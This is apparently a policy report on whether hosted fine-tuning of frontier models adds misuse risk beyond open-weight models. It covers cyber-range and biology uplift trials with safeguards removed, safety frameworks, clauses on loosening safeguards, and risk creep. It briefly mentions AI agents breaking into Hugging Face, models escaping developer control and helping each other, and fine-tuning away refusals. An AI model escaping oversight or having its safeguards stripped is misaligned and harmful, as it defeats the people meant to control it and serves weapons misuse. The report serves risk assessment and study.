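By December the best closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

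AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result still indicates a large difference between closed models released within the same year.

AISI has published no Zero Energy result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since the closed models it matches on Epoch's index are older than GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, a customer who could fine-tune an Astra model and get past the provider's checks would have a capability that no open-weight model offers. If the lag of six to seven months holds, the advantage would last about that long from the Astra model's release.

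### Biology

Direct comparisons in biology are scarce. The best recent one comes from SaferAI, a safety non-profit that tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. The article gives no biology scores, so the size of the capability gap in biology is unknown.

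GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The open-weight model is therefore the relevant baseline for requests like these.

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Its general science tests, FrontierScience and GPQA, are indirect evidence of ability in biology because they mix it with physics and chemistry. GLM-5.2 was within about 9 points of the best closed model on FrontierScience and within about 4 on GPQA. Laboratory work also relies on visual observation, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

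The 2025 results for gpt-oss give a rough estimate of the lag in biology specifically. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss matched o3, which was nearly four months older, so the lag was about four months. It was longer on most of OpenAI's own tests.

According to AISI's trends report, the best models released by October 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If open-weight models trail in biology by the four to eight months that AISI gives for general ability, they reached that level by the middle of 2026. This extrapolates from general ability, and AISI's warning about its cyber results is a reason for caution. If the estimate is right, the frontier's remaining lead in biology is mostly above expert level on such tests, where a few more points may do little for a novice whose difficulties are practical.

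### What moves the baseline

Not everyone has the hardware to run the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, more than four times what Inkling needs. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone limited to such a card could therefore be up to a year behind, and would gain correspondingly more from hosted fine-tuning of a new frontier model.

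The open-weight baseline also depends on the frontier. Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) found that ordinary outputs from frontier models can improve an open-weight model, closing about 40% of the gap in one chemistry test.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is stronger in general ability than in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's safeguards block the most advanced answers. The evidence is circumstantial, and GLM-5.3's exploit scores a month later show that weak cyber results need not last long.

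In the marginal-uplift calculation, O1 therefore depends partly on what frontier providers already sell without fine-tuning. A provider that sells ordinary access to its best model, but doesn't let customers fine-tune it, may still be helping the open-weight alternative improve. An evaluator who ignores this will tend to set the open-weight baseline too low and overstate what fine-tuning access adds.

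## What trials with human participants show

Most of the comparisons so far have been between models working alone. But a malicious user would be following a model's advice, and people can fail at tasks that a model describes correctly. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers run *uplift trials*, which work much like clinical trials.

### Why a model's score may not carry over to its user

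OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). Epoch AI found that models had scored close to perfect on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. These results do not show that a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's work.

Written tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. Experts write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and a trained eye, which are hard to learn from text. Tests can also understate the help, because someone who spends hours with several models, checking one against another, might get more out of them than a test with one question at a time would measure.

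In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the model. The control group does the same task without the model, usually with internet search. The task stands in for a harmful one, so participants either use similar skills on harmless materials or write a plan that nobody carries out. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the researchers measure uplift against the control group's result.

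### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

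The control group had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and read-only access to forums. The researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment.

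The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

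AI helped participants more with starting tasks than with finishing them. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

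The chat logs help explain the small effect. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group grew less confident in the models, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Specialist fine-tuning might correct some of the wrong sequences, but it would probably help less with problems that people solved by watching a video.

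A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave laboratory work to employees who had never done any. Its control group also had only the internet. Each group had five people. The results tended to favor the group with AI, but the groups were too small to establish an effect.

### What the null result excludes

The success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it are too uncertain to show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. Their ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. In percentage points, a standard calculation (Newcombe's method) puts the effect between a loss of about 10 and a gain of about 7.

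That does exclude the large effect many people expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 points. The subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%.

The trial cannot rule out smaller effects because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

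The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools or more practised users could increase the effect.

Even a large measured uplift would not increase risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This estimate is not a measurement, but it fits the earlier point that a gain at one stage has less effect overall when an attack can fail at others.

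The trial's control group had no AI, so the measured effect includes any help an open-weight model could have given. The marginal uplift from a frontier model without its filters was therefore probably modest for beginners in a laboratory in mid-2025. The trial doesn't show what specialist fine-tuning would have added.

### Trials that end with an answer or a plan

Trials done at a desk are older and easier to run. In early 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students internet access, with or without GPT-4, and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after statistical correction.

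The results with 2025 models are more striking. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The control group could search the internet but had to avoid AI features. The other group could also use several frontier models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

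Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, which is between three and four times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the trial was not purely randomised, because ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order.

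Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. On many tests, the best model alone did better than the people using models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, it scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices evidently failed to use much of what the models could do, so a more capable model might not help them in proportion to its score.

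AI access showed no benefit on one of the eight sets of tasks, Long-Form Virology, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, giving the control group better resources can eliminate the measured uplift, and an open-weight model would be a much better resource than a single paper.

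Almost 90% of the participants with access to AI in this study gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so refusals seem to have provided little protection. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing would therefore have added little on questions like these, though it might add more on openly malicious requests.

Anthropic has run several trials in which people have up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group has basic internet resources, and the other group also has Claude with its safeguards removed. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and those written with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times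 as high.

If both figures use the same control group, people with Opus 4 scored about one and a half times as high as people with Sonnet 4 (2.53/1.70 = 1.49). But Anthropic found that each model beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The trial may have measured a practical difference that the questions did not. The gap between the two groups may also be due to chance, because one or two unusually able people can shift the average of such a small group.

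Anthropic has since added a Creative Biology Uplift Trial, listed in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its newer Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who have far more skill and money than the beginners in these trials. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on a user's existing expertise, and that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

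Amazon ran the largest of the planning trials, using a model version that it had not yet released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The control group planned without the model, with internet access through a traditional search engine. A second group planned with the model from the start, and a third planned without it, then revised the plan with its help on a second day. Each group had 35 to 49 people for each type of attack. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

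An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revisions. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet in every field, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in some of the sampled conversations, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. As in the laboratory trial, good advice did not reliably produce a better result. Amazon then added safety training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the company's thresholds in repeat tests.

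Gupta and colleagues also found that, in at least one field, the model had significant but opposite effects on new plans and on revisions. This matters for fine-tuning access because someone who already has a plan from an open-weight model would use the frontier model to revise it.

### The comparison that these trials leave out

Every control group had the internet and no AI in the trials at Active Site (the group behind the 153-person study), Los Alamos, Scale AI and Amazon, in Anthropic's acquisition trials, and in the RAND and OpenAI studies. None of these trials gave a control group a fine-tuned open-weight model, and none is described as giving another group a frontier model that a customer had fine-tuned. They therefore did not test the marginal uplift from fine-tuning access in people.

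Anthropic's acquisition trials come closest to measuring the marginal uplift from fine-tuning access, because they used Claude with its safeguards removed, which approximates a model that a customer has fine-tuned only to stop refusing. But they compare Claude with the internet, so they measure the total uplift from AI rather than the marginal uplift. All the trials discussed here concern weapons or biology, so they offer no evidence about cybersecurity, where the recent gaps between open-weight and frontier models are best documented.

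### A trial that would test it

A direct test needs similar people randomly assigned to two groups, both doing the same harmless task with internet access. One group would use the best open-weight model after fine-tuning, and the other a fine-tuned frontier model. A single team should fine-tune both models with the same data and a similar budget, or the trial would partly measure who was better at fine-tuning.

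Participants could use the two models through identical interfaces, without knowing which one they had. This would improve on existing trials. Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had AI, since a language model has no placebo, and people who know they have AI may work differently.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to give both groups the ordinary, safeguarded frontier model. Withholding it would simulate cases where the model refuses a request, while providing it would simulate cases where it answers a dual-use request. A third group with both fine-tuned models would show whether people gain by combining them.

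The required size depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 20%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

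| Success with fine-tuned open-weight model | Success with fine-tuned frontier model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 12% | 14% | about 4,400 |

The last row may be the most realistic for laboratory beginners. Suppose 10% succeed with the internet alone and a frontier model makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial. If an open-weight model provides half of that gain, a trial would have to distinguish a 12% success rate from a 14% one. That would take nearly 9,000 participants, which is not feasible for a laboratory trial.

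Measuring progress on a continuous scale would reduce the number of participants needed. If the average scores of the two groups differ by a fraction d of the standard deviation (the spread between individuals), each group needs 2 × 7.84/d² people, which is about 100 for a d of 0.4 and about 390 for a d of 0.2. However, a higher average score on intermediate steps may not mean that more people could finish.

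A small trial can easily give a non-significant result, so a developer that wanted to show that access adds little would need a different test. It would have to name the largest difference it would tolerate and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If both groups really succeed 10% of the time and the limit is five percentage points, the trial would need about 450 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% test.

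Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 153-person laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 400 people would cost about $5 million and one with 860 about $11 million, but the true figures should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the frontier model in a trial comparing the two could lose its lead before the results appeared. The results would still show how much a capability gap of a known size matters when people use the models, and developers could apply that finding to later pairs of models with a similar gap.

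## How developers use the comparison

Developers can't wait for such a trial every time they release a model. Most leading developers follow a published policy called a *safety framework*. It lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply once a model reaches a stated level, called the *capability threshold*. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

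A developer can use the comparison to argue that a model adds little to what people can already do and so needs no special safeguards. This argument requires evidence about capabilities. A developer can also use the comparison to justify weakening the safeguards on a model it accepts is dangerous, on the grounds that a competitor offers a similar model with weaker ones. This second argument requires the same evidence, plus evidence about the competitor's safeguards and how malicious users would respond.

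| Developer | Version | What the company compares its model with | Fine-tuning access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Competitors' models and protections; for novel weapons, the best models of 2023 | No explicit clause |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | For biology, the tools of 2021; when judging safeguards, other developers' models | Enabling it can trigger a new review |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Not in the clauses on marginal risk |
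| Meta | February 2025 | A world without the particular model | Not in the clauses on marginal risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Not in the clauses on marginal risk |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Not in the clauses on marginal risk |

The last four rows describe the versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

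### Judging that a model adds little

Meta's test is the hardest for a model to meet. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta has identified as potentially catastrophic, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. In the earlier invented example, where the fine-tuned models scored 80 and 60, the frontier model would meet this test only for an attack that becomes feasible between those two scores.

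This test gives an odd result when two companies release similar models at the same time. Suppose both models score 80, and nobody could carry out the attack before. Neither model is essential because an attacker could use the other, so each company could conclude that its own model is below the threshold. Williams and colleagues describe a parallel problem in liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies its definition.

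Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model adds rather than whether it is indispensable. Microsoft counts open-weight models as part of what people already have, so its baseline rises with every strong open-weight release. Amazon looks for "material uplift" over public research and existing tools. Those tools could include other companies' models, but Amazon's only example is internet search. The control group in Amazon's 527-person trial also had internet search.

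Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, a new open-weight model cannot move an OpenAI model out of that category, however capable the new model is. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group later decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers which other developers' models have crossed the same threshold and what is publicly known about their protections.

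Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar method for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

The general argument for comparing models this way is that a developer can see how much difference its own decision makes. Williams and colleagues call marginal risk a sensible approach overall, but they object to developers using a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax their own.

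### Weakening safeguards to match a competitor

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a situation where AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the clause. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

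OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

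Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns protecting a model's weights from theft. The company may lower its recommended security level if a model's capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It argues that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. A thief who can't get one company's weights can steal or download an equally capable model elsewhere.

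None of the six frameworks openly gives competition as a reason, but Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about it, since safeguards take money and time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for research. But Williams and colleagues also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with strong safeguards is better prepared for future regulation.

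Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. Their closest parallel is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory adds fairly little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which frontier AI companies mostly lack.

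### Changes in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy on 24 February, and the version in force since 8 July no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. Anthropic instead changed its underlying promise, which had been to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

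It explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy therefore gives comparison with competitors a larger role, but Anthropic has attached conditions. If it finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how that affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the assessment needs approval from the board and the Long-Term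 Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, as well as from the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

The comparison can also make Anthropic more cautious. If it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match or exceed them. It promises to keep its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, whatever other companies do.

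OpenAI has not finished revising its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. By 18 August 2026, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests had suggested that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that day that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and it designated Astra as Critical two weeks later. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

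OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed on 18 November and describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets legal requirements in California and the European Union and overlaps with the older framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by December 2026, so the April 2025 clause on marginal risk still stands.

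Since the summer, OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction from that clause. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer, paused again in September, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common industry standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

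### What a developer would have to show

To justify weaker safeguards, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, that the competitor's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own protections would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found serious difficulties with each of these steps. They also found that the companies' frameworks did not explain how the companies would carry out the steps.

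Developers have trouble telling whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It knows much less about a competitor's closed model and may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on different tests.

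An open-weight competitor is easier to assess because anyone can download the model and test it. But a developer can still overestimate the model, for instance if it has memorised code used in a test, as Irregular found with GLM-5.3. Overestimating a competitor is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the developer then has a false reason to relax its safeguards. A developer that underestimates the competitor, perhaps because it didn't fine-tune the model, will keep safeguards that it might have been able to drop.

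Protections are harder to observe than capabilities. A tester who gets a harmful answer from a competitor's model learns that the model did not refuse, but not whether the competitor noticed and will later close the account. Companies may keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods, one by training the model to refuse and the other by filtering its answers. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so they probably could not measure anyone else's.

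Experts can even disagree about what a company's framework requires of that company. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model with High cyber capability could also operate independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown that it could. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly supports both readings, because the list of required safeguards doesn't contain this condition but the description of the risk beside it does. An outside company trying to decide whether OpenAI's protections were "equivalent" to its own would first have had to decide which reading was correct.

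This step is usually simple when the competitor's model is open-weight, because users can remove its refusals and nobody monitors them. OpenAI can therefore easily meet its condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The decision then depends mostly on the requirement that total risk not meaningfully rise.

OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", and Anthropic did not define "small". A developer could satisfy the condition of being more protective and still increase the total number of malicious users who get help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 people a year seek help with an attack. Seventy use a competitor's model, whose safeguards stop 60% of them, so 28 get help. The other 30 use the developer's model, whose safeguards stop 95%, so on average 1.5 get help, for a total of 29.5.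 If the developer relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 70%, which is still better than the competitor's, nine of its 30 malicious users get help and the total rises to 37, an increase of about a quarter. The total would have stayed the same only if all 100 had already been using the competitor's model.

How many would switch to the other model, or combine the two, depends on the conditions described earlier. The assessors also have an interest in the result, so they may well overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

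For some kinds of harm, more users mean more risk even when nobody is malicious. Williams and colleagues give as examples bad health advice and models that worsen a user's mental illness. If one company lacks protections against these harms and a second company drops its own, the second company's customers are exposed too. The same applies to fine-tuning services, because ordinary training data can weaken a model's refusals without the customer intending it.

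The risk of losing control over AI systems behaves similarly. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that the combined chance could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

### How small increases add up

Even a correct assessment can lead to a bad outcome if many developers make one after another. The Frontier Model Forum calls this *risk creep*. Suppose every release raises the risk of a catastrophe by 5% over the level just before it, and every developer reasonably judges 5% to be acceptable. After ten releases the risk is

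R₁₀ = R₀ × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 × R₀

After ten releases, the total has risen by 63%, although no developer approved an increase of more than 5%. The rise exceeds 50% because each increase builds on the earlier ones.

| Increase per release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 49% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% | 165% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% |

If six companies each released two models a year, and each release raised the risk by 5%, the risk would be 80% higher after one year. A single 5% increase is far too small for present methods to detect. Even the laboratory trial with 153 beginners would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success.

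The calculation assumes that each release adds to everything before it. If ten companies release nearly identical models in the same month, most of the increase comes from the first one, and the other nine add much less than 5% each. Better defences could also lower the risk between releases. But small errors in the assessments tend to make the problem worse, since a developer that reports 5% when the true figure is 10% is in the bottom row of the table but believes it is in the middle one.

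Williams and colleagues distinguish this gradual process, which they compare to a frog in slowly heating water, from a sudden race to the bottom. In a race, one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race. It does less to prevent creep, because a company can keep that promise at every step while the standard it compares itself with keeps falling.

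### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the models of 2023. In the example, the developer of the tenth model would then have to report an increase of 63% instead of 5%. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative with time. Eventually every capable model will far exceed what people could do in 2021, and the comparison will no longer help a developer tell which models change the present situation.

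Another option is to add a limit on total risk. If developers agreed that the risk must never exceed its starting level by more than 25%, the first four releases in the example would pass, with a total increase of 22%, but the fifth would not, because it would bring the total to 28%. The fifth developer would probably object that its model adds no more than the first one did. Competitors that had not accepted the limit would go ahead anyway, which is Anthropic's reason for no longer making such a promise alone. The limit would also be hard to apply, because nobody can measure the total risk of a rare catastrophe with anything like that precision.

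Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of this remedy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. The policy sets no numerical limit, so a high risk estimate would not by itself stop a release.

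Anthropic also publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, which allows others to check it. It shares the full reports with at least 200 employees. However, the policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the rewrite of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers a policy that honestly reflects a company's constraints to one that the company would not keep.

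Publishing the reports would help most if they included the comparison itself, with both models' scores, the effort evaluators put into getting the best performance from each, and the largest increase in risk the developer would accept. OpenAI did not publish criteria for an acceptable increase for gpt-oss, despite METR's request.

### Thresholds and fine-tuning access

OpenAI treats High capability as significantly increasing existing risks, which calls for safeguards before release. It treats Critical capability as creating a qualitatively new threat, which calls for safeguards during development as well. Its models reached the relevant thresholds over about 14 months.

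| Date | Model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and had begun to strengthen its safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised programming model, but a month later GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the company began releasing the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received this classification because, with the right tools and access, it can find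 unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The models in the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing all predate these classifications. Under OpenAI's framework, "enabling finetuning" can bring a released model back under review if the earlier reports on its capabilities and safeguards no longer fit. If OpenAI offered fine-tuning on a newer model, the framework would require evaluators to test a version that almost never refuses and to adapt their methods to the access users would have. It gives fine-tuning as an example of such a method when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. The same principle seems to cover a hosted service, though the framework does not mention that case.

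OpenAI would then need to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. The framework describes three claims it could make: that malicious users cannot get the model to help them, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that OpenAI gives access only to people it trusts. If customers can train away refusals, the first claim is hard to defend, and OpenAI would have to rely mostly on monitoring and vetting its customers.

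Anthropic's policy has no clause on fine-tuning by customers. It recommends that developers show that their "product surfaces", which would normally include a fine-tuning service, will not make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, and Anthropic currently offers fine-tuning to customers through a partnership with Amazon.

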